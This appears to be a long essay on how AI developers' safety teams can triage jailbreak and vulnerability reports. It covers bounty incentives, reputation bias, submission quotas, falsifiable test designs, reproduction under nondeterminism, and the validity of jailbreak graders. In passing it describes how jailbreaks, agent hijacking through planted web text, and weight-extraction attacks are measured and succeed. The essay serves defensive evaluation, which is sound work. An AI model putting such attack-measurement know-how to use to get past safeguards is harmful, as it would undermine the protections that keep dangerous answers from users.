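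The effect of payment depends on how much effort a report takes. If someone can produce and send a report for a dollar's worth of time and computing, a $500 reward makes this profitable on average when more than one report in 500 succeeds. With the $50,000 that OpenAI offers for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, the threshold falls to one in 50,000. A company that opened such a large reward to everyone would probably receive many worthless reports, which is one practical argument for the closed programmes that AI developers prefer.

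A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for each one that proves real. Reporters would then lose money unless at least half of their reports were real. This would deter almost everyone who sends reports at random, but it would also deter careful people who are only 30% sure. A safety team should want to hear from them, because a serious claim can be worth checking even if the chance that it's real is below 1%. People would also have to pay to do a company a favour, and some of them will publish the technique or forget about it instead.

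Stenberg also described a report from May 2025 that claimed a new attack on curl and included a proof of concept and the output of a debugging session. He says he wasted far too much time on it before establishing that the function it described did not exist in curl and that the reporter had faked the debugging session. A one-minute search of the code for the function's name could have stopped the report. Such a search works equally well when the reporter has a new account, isn't interested in money and feels no shame.

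### Filtering by reputation

Many bug bounty platforms keep a score for each reporter. On HackerOne, a report adds 7 points if it leads to a fix and nothing if it is informative but needs no action. It subtracts 5 points if the company marks it "not applicable" and 10 if it is spam. If all of a reporter's reports either lead to a fix or are marked "not applicable", about 42% must lead to a fix to keep the score from falling. Companies can use the scores to decide whose reports to read first or whom to admit. In the summer of 2026, GitHub introduced tiers in its bug bounty to separate verified researchers from everyone else. *Apple's bug bounty program is drowning in so much AI slop* (Cluley, 2026) describes the tier for verified researchers as invitation-only.

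A reporter's past record is legitimate evidence because it provides a base rate for that person's reports. It becomes a problem if reviewers let it override the report's contents. Zheng and colleagues, who showed how poorly GPT-5 recognised invalid reports, also looked for this kind of favouritism. They found 259 pairs of disclosed HackerOne reports that described the same type of flaw in very similar words but received different outcomes.

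In 155 of those pairs (60%), the reporter with the higher reputation had the better outcome. In 66 pairs (25%), that reporter had the worse outcome, and in the remaining 38 the two had equal scores. Excluding ties, the reporter with the higher reputation did better 70% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% we would expect if reputation made no difference.

Some of this gap may have other causes. A successful report adds 7 points to the reporter's reputation, so a high reputation can be a result of success as well as a cause of it. The study counted missing scores as zero, and its measure of similarity ignored videos and attachments, where much of the evidence may be. The two reports in a pair could also concern different companies. In one example, a reporter with 8,342 points and another with 44 described the same weakness, which lets an attacker trick people into clicking on a hidden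 page. The first company fixed it. The second said nothing sensitive could be changed that way on its site, which may well have been true.

Zheng and colleagues also examined borderline cases, using the RoBERTa model they had trained on past decisions. Among reports that RoBERTa classified as invalid, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from reporters with above-median reputations and 31% of the others. The researchers conclude that reviewers are more lenient towards people they trust.

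A simpler explanation is that reporters with high reputations send better reports. The error rates in the paper imply that reviewers accepted about 93% of all reports from the high-reputation group and 79% from the low-reputation group. RoBERTa was about a tenth as likely to reject a valid report as an invalid one. Applying that ratio to each group's starting odds gives almost the same gap as the one the researchers found, without any leniency in the borderline cases:

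| Reporter's reputation | All reports accepted | Accepted despite RoBERTa's rejection | Expected without extra leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 93% | 59% | 57% |
| Below the median | 79% | 31% | 28% |

This does not rule out favouritism by the reviewers, which may itself have contributed to the 93% and 79% figures. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to send identical reports under different names.

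In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague, and varied which author's name, if any, the reviewers saw. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's name. The experiment used a single paper, and judging a finance paper is more subjective than checking whether a program crashes. A jailbreak report is somewhere in between, since a triager can see whether the model answered but has to judge how harmful the answer is.

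A low reputation is also a weak reason to reject a report. In the table, reporters with below-median reputations sent about 74% of the invalid reports, but also 46% of the valid ones. A low reputation therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.62, which would lower a 15% chance that a report is valid to 10%. A team that ignored everyone below the median would miss almost half of the valid reports. The table covers disclosed reports, an unusually high share of which are valid, so the ratio may be different in an ordinary inbox.

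The score is most useful for choosing which of two similar reports to read first. Once somebody has run the reporter's prompt several times and seen the model comply, the reporter's history adds almost no evidence about whether the technique works. A safety team that hides the reporter's name from the specialist who judges the output would lose little information and avoid the bias Huber and colleagues measured.

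### Pauses and quotas

Google went further by closing its reward programme for flaws in its own open-source software, such as the Go programming language, to new reports of product vulnerabilities after 1 October 2026. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) reports that Google said the "vast majority" of the automated reports it had been receiving were invalid. Google is still processing earlier reports and plans to say more about the programme's future in the first quarter of 2027.

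Google made an exception to the pause for flaws in the software supply chain, where an attacker who tampers with one component can reach everyone who builds on it. It also directed researchers to its other reward programmes, some of which still accept reports. These measures limit the harm of the pause, because the team can still hear about the flaws that would affect the most people. The exception depends on the type of flaw, so reporters cannot qualify just by rating their own reports as critical.

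Apple kept its programme running, but in June 2026 it capped how many reports each researcher can have open at once and introduced a 30-day cooling-off period. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* recounts an investigation by the *Financial Times*. Apple confirmed both measures to the newspaper and said researchers can "easily request an increase" in the cap at any time so that critical reports get through.

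The *Financial Times* reported on Bynario, a seven-person security startup that had sent Apple eight reports in 2025, at least one of which led to a fix. In 2026, Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in macOS within three weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). 9to5Mac reported that Apple's system blocked further submissions after Bynario had reported five flaws that year. The unreported findings included a way to combine several flaws that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple contacted Bynario and began reviewing its findings after the *Financial Times* asked about them.

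Other outlets disagree about the details. TechSpot says the quota initially blocked the five reports themselves. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, places the blocked flaw in the Mac's screen-sharing feature and gives an estimated black-market value of $100,000 to $200,000. But according to TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported*, on 27 July Apple fixed a screen-sharing flaw that Bynario had found. That was before the newspaper's story, and Apple was still reviewing Bynario's other findings afterwards, so some outlets may have merged two different flaws. The accounts agree that the quota delayed a serious finding, and none says an attacker used it in the meantime.

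A cap on open reports restricts researchers more when the company is slow to close them. Suppose each researcher may have five reports open and the company takes 60 days to close each one. A researcher with 50 findings would have to wait about 18 months after the first report to file the last five. If the company closed reports in six days, the same researcher could file everything within two months. The cap therefore delays researchers most when the company is busiest, which is also when it is least likely to find the flaws itself.

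Still, the cap has the advantage of making researchers choose which findings to send first, and Bynario knew more about its 50 flaws than anyone at Apple did. If researchers send their most serious finding first, a cap of five does much less harm than the number of blocked reports suggests. This works less well when researchers can't tell which findings are serious, or discover the worst one after using up the quota. Apple's offer to raise the limit is meant for that case. Bynario's experience suggests that the offer was not enough, although it is unclear from the reports whether the company had asked for an increase.

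### Whether to restrict reports at all

Ellis, who warned about the harm done by false dismissals, objects to limits on AI-assisted reports, on researchers with low reputations, and on how many reports someone can have open. He accepts such limits only to buy time, because he thinks the bottleneck is the triage team's ability to process reports. He would rather improve the quality of reports by educating researchers and giving them better tools than restrict submissions.

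Maintainers who restrict reports mostly accept that this has a drawback. Months before Ellis published his objection, Stenberg told his audience that every way of limiting reports makes them harder to submit, which he called unfortunate. He argued that maintainers have little choice. Most open-source projects have a single maintainer, often working unpaid in their spare time, with no triage department to reorganise. Educating researchers would not help them much either, because it takes time and many people who send bad reports sincerely believe that the AI has found something.

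Both positions are reasonable for the organisations they describe. A volunteer who cannot read every report will leave some unread under any policy, and reporters at least know what to expect if the limit is published. Ellis's objection has more force against Apple, Google or a large AI developer, which can hire triagers and build tools to test reports automatically. A large company that restricts reports for years is choosing to save money even though people may be harmed by the flaws it doesn't hear about.

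If an AI developer does need a limit, it should exempt reports that meet criteria a triager can verify quickly. A severity label shouldn't qualify a report, as curl's experience with reports marked "critical" showed. Apple already asks researchers for a working exploit and a concise explanation, and tells them to avoid lengthy descriptions written by AI. A developer could exempt any report that names a current model, includes the exact prompt, and shows the model answering a question about a weapon when it should have refused. A reporter could fake the transcript, but an employee would discover this by running the prompt.

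## Turning a vague claim into one that can fail

A report that names no model and includes no prompt gives a safety team nothing to test. If the team asks for more details, the reporter may send several pages of theory, so it is more useful to ask what result would show that the claim is wrong.

### What a claim rules out

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), Popper recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that this new case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

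Popper came to think that the theory's apparent strength was its weakness, because it fitted any behaviour. According to the theory, a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one both need to prove to themselves that they dare to act as they do. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and astronomers would have refuted it in 1919 if they had found no such shift.

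Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would conflict with it, a property called falsifiability. A good theory "forbids certain things to happen", and the more it forbids, the better. Evidence supports a theory only if it comes from a test the theory could have failed.

Bayes' rule leads to a similar conclusion. The invented reporter claims that a "recursive semantic resonance" dissolves the "ethical layer" of language models. If a model answers a forbidden question, that fits the claim, but if it refuses, the reporter can say that the layer has dissolved and the model is refusing out of habit. When each outcome is as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the test cannot change the odds that the claim is true.

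Suppose the reporter instead predicts that a particular model will answer a particular question. If the model has a 90% chance of answering when the technique works and a 1% chance when it doesn't, an answer would raise the probability that the claim is true from 2.4% to about 69%, and a refusal would lower it to about 0.25%.

### Blaming something other than the claim

Even a precise prediction can fail for reasons unrelated to the claim. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists derive predictions from a theory together with auxiliary assumptions. If the predicted observation does not occur, the theory, the assumptions or both are false, but logic alone is not enough to determine which.

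Pigliucci's *The Demarcation Problem* gives the example of Uranus, whose orbit did not match the predictions of Newtonian mechanics. Astronomers kept Newton's theory, dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, and soon discovered Neptune. In a jailbreak test, *H* is the claim that the technique works. *A* includes the assumptions that the employee copied the prompt exactly, used the same settings, and tested the same version of the model and its classifiers.

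Popper accepted that people can always rescue a theory this way, but thought that this lowered the theory's scientific status. Lakatos objected in his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) that scientists do it constantly. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, it could not properly explain even the motion of the moon.

Lakatos preferred to judge what he called a research programme, in which scientists protect a hard core of central claims by adjusting the assumptions around it. The programme is progressive if it leads scientists to discover new facts, as when Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet decades in advance. It is degenerating if its supporters only devise explanations for facts they already know. His example was Marxism, whose followers explained each failed prediction after the event.

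The rescue of Newton's theory was progressive because astronomers could look for the missing planet. A reporter's claim that the developer changed a classifier on Tuesday can be tested in a similar way if the developer can check its logs to see whether the technique worked on Monday.

Lakatos set no deadline for a research programme to succeed. He thought a young one might need decades, and that people could honestly stay with a degenerating one as long as its record was public. A safety team can't wait decades, but it can close a report with a note of which tests failed and let the reporter submit a better report later.

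### Whether the reporter is a crank

*The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (Laudan, 1983) argues that philosophers should stop looking for a line between science and pseudoscience. Drawing one would require conditions that every science meets and nothing else does. A condition that is merely necessary can only rule activities out as science, and one that is merely sufficient can only rule them in. Laudan found no proposed criterion that did both.

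He complained that the falsifiability criterion would make flat-Earthers and astrologers scientific if they named some observation that would change their minds. It would also leave unclear whether claims such as "there are atoms" are scientific, because failing to find something doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. He added that testability "entails nothing whatever about belief-worthiness". He advised people to drop words like "pseudo-science" and examine the evidence for each claim.

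His point about existence claims matters for triage. "There is a way past this model's safeguards" may well be true, but no number of failed attempts would refute it. A team can test a more specific claim, such as "This prompt gets past the safeguards at least half the time."

According to *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem* (Bárdos and Tuboly, 2025), Laudan's criticism put the question of how to separate science from pseudoscience out of fashion for decades. Pigliucci, who was among those who later defended work on the question, thinks the demand for necessary and sufficient conditions is old-fashioned. Nobody can define "game" that way, since some games have no winner and others have no second player, yet people use the word without trouble. He would rate each field on two scales, empirical support and theoretical soundness. Astrology scores very low on both, even though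 its claims are testable, because it has failed properly controlled tests and conflicts with established physics.

In *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, Boudry describes a growing consensus that no "silver bullet" separates science from nonscience. He considers the genuine question to be how to tell sound inquiry from its imitations, and he distinguishes this from the territorial question of where science ends and another field, such as philosophy, begins.

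Sven Ove Hansson suggests in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) that a claim is pseudoscientific if it is unscientific and belongs to a doctrine whose main proponents present it as the most reliable knowledge on its subject. He considers the concept necessary because such doctrines come with defences against criticism. A paleontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's will probably accept good arguments against the identification, whereas a typical creationist who believes that humans lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex* will avoid such arguments. A biochemist who misreads one experiment has done bad science, but in Hansson's view it becomes pseudoscience if she keeps running sloppy experiments to support the same rejected idea.

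Hansson and Pigliucci make a good case that the distinction between science and pseudoscience is real, but Laudan's advice is more useful to a triager. Hansson's distinction depends on how people behave over time, and the triager has only one message from a stranger. Crackpot checklists score the writer along with the theory, but the triager can leave open whether the reporter is a crank and ask only whether the claim rules out a result that the team could observe.

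A claim that passes this test may still be false. "This prompt works on Model A every time" is easy to test and may fail on the first run. Someone who has found a real flaw may also describe it too vaguely to test, and Popper said that even pseudoscience "may happen to stumble on the truth". The team should therefore try to make a vague report testable before closing it.

### Rewriting the invented report

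The invented report claims, in effect, that semantic resonance collapses alignment in every model. The table restates this as a claim that could fail. Model A is fictional.

| What a test needs | Original claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| System | Every model | Model A, version 3.1, through the developer's programming interface, with default settings and no memory |
| Technique | Semantic resonance | The exact text that the reporter supplies, placed before each request |
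| Requests | None given | Ten that Model A normally refuses, chosen by the team before the test |
| Success | Alignment collapses | A usable answer to the request |
| Number of runs | None given | Ten per request, each in a new conversation, making 100 |
| Comparison | None given | Another 100 runs of the same requests without the text |
| Predicted result | No safeguard survives | At least 50 successes in 100 |
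| Refuting result | None given | Fewer than 30 successes in 100 |

The team can draft the right-hand column, but the reporter should supply the text and correct the rest before anyone runs the test. Popper insisted that people agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory. If the reporter and the team wait until after the test to agree, the reporter can say that the team tested a different claim, and the team can decide that a borderline answer was not usable. For the same reason, whoever judges the answers should not know which runs included the text.

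The reporter should choose the model on which the technique works best. If the technique fails there, the claim that it works on every model is false. The team should choose the requests, because a reporter could pick ten that the model often answers anyway. The team can keep the list private if the requests are dangerous, as long as it fixes the list in advance.

One refusal would refute the literal claim that "no safeguard survives it", but a technique that works 90% of the time would still be a serious problem. The team should therefore let the reporter claim a success rate below 100%. The example leaves a gap between 50 and 30 to allow for bad luck. The number of runs needed depends on the rate claimed.

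An attack should count as a success only if the model gives an answer that it would otherwise have withheld. It is not enough for the model to say that its ethics have dissolved, because a prompt about dissolving them may lead it to play that part as it would any other.

The test could turn out in several ways:

| Successes with the text | Successes without it | What the team has learned |
|---|---|---|
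| 4 | 3 | The claim is false for Model A, and therefore for "every model" |
| 62 | 3 | The claim holds for Model A and is untested elsewhere |
| 20 | 3 | The claim is false as worded, but the text gets past the safeguards about a fifth of the time |
| 62 | 60 | The text does little or nothing, but Model A now answers requests that it used to refuse |

In the last two cases, a team that recorded only whether the claim had passed would miss a real problem. It should keep the counts and read what the model wrote.

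Even 62 successes against 3 would not show that semantic resonance exists, since the text might work because it is long or confusing. To find out, the team would have to compare it with other long, confusing texts. The result may help them design a fix, but they can confirm the vulnerability without accepting the reporter's theory.

If the reporter will not agree to any version of the test, the team can close the report as untestable. It should use that word, because it has not found the claim to be false.

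### When the reporter explains away a failure

Suppose the test produces the first result in the table, and the reporter gives a reason why it failed. The reason may be correct. Following Lakatos, the team should work out what else it would expect to see if the reason were correct, and look for it.

The reporter may say that the technique works only from their account. This could be true because some chatbots remember earlier conversations or follow a user's standing instructions, and developers sometimes give different users different versions. The team can ask the reporter to try again from a new account with memory turned off, or it can replay the original conversation with the same memory and instructions. If the technique works only with that memory and those instructions, it may still be a vulnerability, since an attacker could set up an account the same way. If it also fails from the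 reporter's account with nothing changed, the reporter's claim is wrong.

Another common reply is that the company patched the flaw after receiving the report. This could be true, and the reporter may have no way to check. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that users of hosted software often cannot see which version they are using.

The developer holds most of the evidence here. It can check whether it changed anything between the reporter's test and its own, find the reporter's session in its logs, or run the prompt on an older version if it kept one. If nothing changed, a change can't explain why the two tests gave different results. If the logs show the model giving a forbidden answer before the change, the reporter was right and deserves the credit, even though there may be nothing left to fix. If the developer has neither the logs nor the old version, it should record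 the claim as unresolved.

A reporter may also say that the team lacks the framework to understand the discovery. An attack can take skill, for instance if each message has to respond to the model's last answer, so an employee following written instructions might fail where the reporter would succeed. The team can let the reporter carry out the attack on a test account, using the team's requests and the agreed definition of success. The team can then check whether the model answered those requests without having to understand the reporter's theory.

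If the reporter insists that only believers can judge the result, the claim no longer rules anything out. Popper heard the same defence from admirers of Marx and Freud, who attributed other people's doubts to class interest or repression.

Finally, the reporter may say that the model is only pretending to refuse. A prompt could conceivably change a model's internal processing without changing its answers, so the team can ask what the altered model would do differently. If the reporter can't name a difference, an attacker has gained nothing that the team could observe or fix.

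If an explanation's own prediction fails, that counts as another failed test. As with any other check, the team can then stop once the remaining probability falls below the threshold.

### What reporting forms collect

A good form can collect some of this information before a triager has to ask for it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine provided a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on one run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation.

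Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter reached it (the website, the programming interface or another company's product) and where the reporter is, because laws differ by location. Most of the forms had a specific field only for the model's name. A team that receives such a form can't tell whether it is testing the same system the reporter used.

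Longpre and colleagues then designed their own form, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reporters who answer yes to the last question receive directions to the proper authorities and cannot continue, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other answers determine which questions follow.

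The full form has up to 30 fields, six of which are required. The required fields identify the reporter and the system, classify and describe the flaw, and give its impact and the date, although the paper elsewhere makes contact details optional. Reporters can add steps for reproducing the flaw, figures on how reliably it occurs, evidence files, and a session identifier. The developer can use the identifier to find the conversation in its logs, which would help settle a dispute about a patch.

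The invented reporter could complete every required field without making the claim testable, by entering "all language models" as the system and "loss of alignment" as the impact. The paper lists no field, required or optional, for a comparison condition or a result that would refute the claim. This is a reasonable compromise for a public form, since a triager can ask for the missing parts later. The security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted warned that too many required fields would discourage reports.

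The paper's sample report is much more specific. It describes an attack that recovered part of the weights of two OpenAI models and gives one internal dimension of each, 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI knows the true values, so it could check them without running anything. The dimensions alone would be weak evidence, because both are powers of two that a knowledgeable person might guess. But the report also describes recovering entire weight matrices with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, which nobody could do by guessing.

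FLARE-AI can send one report to many developers and coordinators at once, so someone who finds a widespread flaw wouldn't have to fill in a form for each company. But if 20 developers each spent two hours on the same unfounded report, they would lose 40 hours in total, unless one of them tested it first and told the others. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether the form increases reporting or speeds up triage.

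### Reporters who were convinced by a chatbot

Some people who send vague claims sincerely believe them because a chatbot told them they had made a discovery. The LessWrong post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) lists signs that this has happened. The chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough during a long conversation, the person has published no peer-reviewed research in the field, and the idea is described with words such as "recursive", "quantum" or "coherence". The chatbot may also have said that the person's doubts show the idea is valid.

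The guide recommends that the person first decide how much weight to give a different model's opinion, then describe the idea to that model with memory turned off and without saying whose idea it is. Next, they should write down a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publicly record what it predicts, and run an experiment that could refute it. They should wait until after the experiment to share a short account with links to the data.

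For a jailbreak, the first step should be to run the prompt in a new conversation with memory turned off. The result is much stronger evidence than another model's opinion of the theory. The second step is similar to the rewriting in the table, and a reporter who has completed it has done most of the triager's work.

A commenter objected that the guide's standard for science is too strict, since scientists also do valuable work by collecting observations or explaining existing results, but agreed that the steps are a good way to convince people who have little time. eggsyntax replied that the people who most need the advice would treat any exception as applying to them. The objection is weaker for jailbreak claims, because someone who says a technique changes what a model does should usually be able to name a change to look for.

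The guide also warns against dismissing an idea just because someone used AI to produce it. Another reader, commenting on *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, recognised their own project in the warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated". They had written to experts and never heard back, and they thought such warnings could discourage people with sensible ideas. If a safety team answered vague reports with a blank copy of the rewriting table, these people would at least know what to send next.

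## Asking for a reproduction and reading the result

Once the reporter has accepted a testable version of the claim, the team should ask for the material needed to test it, starting with what the reporter already has. That material takes little effort to send and may settle the claim early.

### What to ask for, and in what order

The team should start by asking for the full, unedited transcript of one successful attempt. Anyone who has seen an attack work can usually copy the conversation in a minute. The hypothetical reporter says the method works on all major systems, so several transcripts should exist. Suppose, as before, that half of reporters with a real finding and a tenth of the others would send something testable. Receiving something testable raises the chance that this reporter has broken at least one model from 2.4% to about 11%, and receiving nothing testable lowers it to 1.3%.

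Anyone can fabricate a transcript, so the team should also ask for the session identifier, or the account name and the time of the session, and check the transcript against its logs.

Next, the team should ask which model, version, product and settings the reporter used, when they ran the test, and how many attempts they needed. Longpre and colleagues point out that Claude alone comes in several model families, versions and modes. If the team tests the wrong combination, a failure to reproduce the result may have no bearing on the claim. The team should also ask about hidden context, such as saved memories, custom instructions and uploaded files. Security researchers who tried early versions of Longpre and colleagues' form wanted an "unknown" option, which is sensible because people using a chat website often can't see the settings.

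The team can then ask for a minimal demonstration, the shortest prompt that still produces the effect. This shows whether the effect depends on something earlier in the conversation, and it gives the team less to read. Shortening a prompt is hard when a model's answers vary. If a technique works half the time, three attempts in a row will all fail one time in eight, so a reporter who deletes an irrelevant sentence and then sees three failures may wrongly conclude that the sentence was essential. The team should therefore not insist on a minimal version, and it can skip this step if the original prompt is short.

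Finally, an employee should run the prompt from a fresh account with no memory or custom instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which covered one model in one product, similarly required a single prompt to get answers to all five test questions "from a clean chat". If the prompt works under these conditions, the reporter did not invent the effect, and it does not depend on anything stored in the reporter's account. The team still has to run the prompt several times to rule out luck.

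### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so identical requests should get identical answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that answers from hosted models still vary. Suiche's *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* reports that the company sent one request to an open model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, which matched for the first 102 tokens before diverging.

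According to the explanation that Willison (2025) quotes, a model's answers to the same prompt vary mainly because the load on the server changes. A busy server processes more requests together, which changes the order in which it adds numbers and therefore the rounding errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and version of the processors also affect the answers. In models that reason at length, a tiny difference near the start can lead to a different conclusion.

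A team should not suspect fabrication just because the answer it gets from the model is worded differently from the reporter's. But a close match is strong evidence that a transcript is genuine. If both tests used temperature zero and the first hundred words are the same, the reporter almost certainly got those words from the model.

The model may also have changed between the two tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests to hosted models. In just over four months, the researchers detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints (15% of the total). Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked some of the hosting companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details,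 though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. A reporter who waits a month for a reply may therefore be unable to reproduce their own finding.

### Counting successes and failures

Suppose a reporter claims that a technique works 50% of the time, and the model answers the same forbidden request 5% of the time without it. Each success in the reproduction then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 10 (50% / 5%), and each failure multiplies them by about 0.53 (50% / 95%).

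Three successes and two failures multiply the odds that the claim is true by 10 × 10 × 10 × 0.526 × 0.526, or about 277. A claim that started with a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99, now has odds of about 2.8 to 1 in its favour. The table shows every possible result of five runs.

| Successes in five runs | Odds multiplied by | A 1% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.8% |
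| 2 | 15 | 13% |
| 3 | 277 | 74% |
| 4 | 5,263 | 98% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.9% |

One success in five attempts is slight evidence against a claim that a technique works half the time, because such a technique would usually succeed more than once. The team should still read the successful answer, since it contains something the model should not have produced.

Five failures are strong evidence against a 50% success rate but weak evidence against a lower one. A technique that works 10% of the time fails five times in a row 59% of the time.

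The calculation also depends on the background rate, which the team has to measure by sending the same requests without the technique. If the model answers 30% of the time anyway, three successes in five multiply the odds by only 2.4, and a 1% chance rises to 2.3%.

Under OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, the hijacking of another person's AI agent "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". The announcement doesn't give a number of runs, which matters for borderline cases. In ten runs, an attack with a true success rate of 50% has only a 62% chance of succeeding at least five times, while one with a true rate of 40% has a 37% chance. In 100 runs, the 40% attack has only about a 3% chance of succeeding at least 50 times.

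The rule is reasonable for deciding what to pay for, because staff can confirm a reliable attack quickly, but it would be a poor test of whether an attack is dangerous. If an attacker planted text on a page that 10,000 agents read, and the text hijacked one in ten, the attacker would control about 1,000 agents. Someone using an unreliable jailbreak can also try again.

### When the success is in the grading

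These calculations are valid only if the team can recognise a success. Many early jailbreak papers counted any answer that was not an explicit refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to repeat a published attack with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The original paper had printed a shortened answer that seemed to contain instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues ran the attack, the full answers were generally "vacuous or incoherent", with no usable information about explosives. A triager who accepts an excerpt instead of a full transcript could mistake a useless answer for a successful attack.

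Souly and colleagues then paid five people to rate answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), which gave them 1,361 rated answers for testing automatic graders. A grader that only searched for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 too high on average. Their own grader, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages its ratings for how specific and how convincing the answer is. Its scores were 0.01 too high on average.

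Most individual jailbreaks did worse than their inventors had claimed, but the models were not safe. When Souly and colleagues took the highest-scoring response from 37 jailbreaks for each question, the average score for each of three models was between 0.95 and 0.99.

A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, so the answers were easy to judge. Far fewer people can judge whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work.

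Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, applied eight jailbreaks, and checked whether the answers that came back were correct. They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

*jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy*

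Accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered. One version of Llama 3.1 normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. The most damaging jailbreak reduced that accuracy by 91% (the jailbreak's "tax"), to about 8%. Other jailbreaks had almost no tax, and a jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

The wrong answers could look competent. In one example, a model wrote a detailed solution that gave 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20, although it had solved a harmless version of the same problem correctly.

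The models in the study are now old, and a model trained to refuse math questions may not behave like one that refuses questions about weapons. But the study gives a good reason to record compliance and correctness separately. If the model complied but its answer was useless, the team has still found a gap in the safeguards, and an attacker might exploit it with a method that reduces accuracy less. The severity of the gap depends partly on whether a correct answer would help someone who already has weaker models.

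More recent work shows how much the choice of grader still matters. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models with three graders. A search for refusal phrases counted one attack as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), while a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions counted only four (2.7%). The researchers reviewed 50 of the answers and found that 31 merely restated the request.

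No grader was always the strictest, so choosing the strictest one would not solve the problem. For another attack, a trained classifier found no successes, while the language model found 56 in 150. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the graders against independent human labels, so their results can't establish which one was right. A safety team should have a person read some of the answers that its automatic grader passed and some that it failed.

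Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. With one try per request, the success rate was zero under every grading method. They then sent each request 100 times and counted it as answered if any try succeeded. The rate rose to 100% when graded by the search for refusal phrases, 50% by the language model, and about 42% by the researchers' own informal reading. A reporter who tries a hundred times and sends the best answer may therefore credit the technique with a success that repetition alone would have produced. Running the same request equally often without the technique guards against this.

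*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of success rates are "apples-to-oranges". For example, a reporter may claim a 90% success rate while the team measures 20%, and both may be right. A technique that works on 20% of single runs will work at least once in ten runs about 89% of the time, so the reporter may have counted ten runs as one success if any of them worked.

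### Asking for what the claim would make easy

The strongest request is for a result that would be easy to produce if the claim were true, almost impossible to produce otherwise, and quick to check. For example, Schnorr (2021) claimed in *Fast Factoring Integers by SVP Algorithms* that his method could factor 800-bit numbers, about 240 digits long, in 84 billion arithmetic operations. The abstract ended, "This destroys the RSA cryptosystem." RSA is a widely used encryption system that is secure only if nobody can quickly find the two prime factors of a very large number.

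Style and reputation were little help in judging this claim. The paper was dense and Schnorr was an eminent cryptographer, but it was an unreviewed preprint that claimed to destroy RSA. Schneier (2021), in *No, RSA Is Not Broken*, replied that the work was "at best" an improvement in factoring. A week later, Schneier noted that the latest version had dropped the sentence about destroying RSA from its abstract. The version Schnorr posted in July included it again.

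A simpler test was to factor a number that nobody had factored. A computer that performs a billion operations a second would finish 84 billion in 84 seconds, and one a thousand times slower would finish within a day. A public list of challenge numbers included an unfactored 862-bit number, and at least one cryptographer asked for its factors. Anyone could have checked them by multiplying them together, without reading the paper, but Schnorr did not supply them.

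Schnorr also claimed he could factor 400-bit numbers, but asking him to factor one would have been a poor test because existing methods could already do it.

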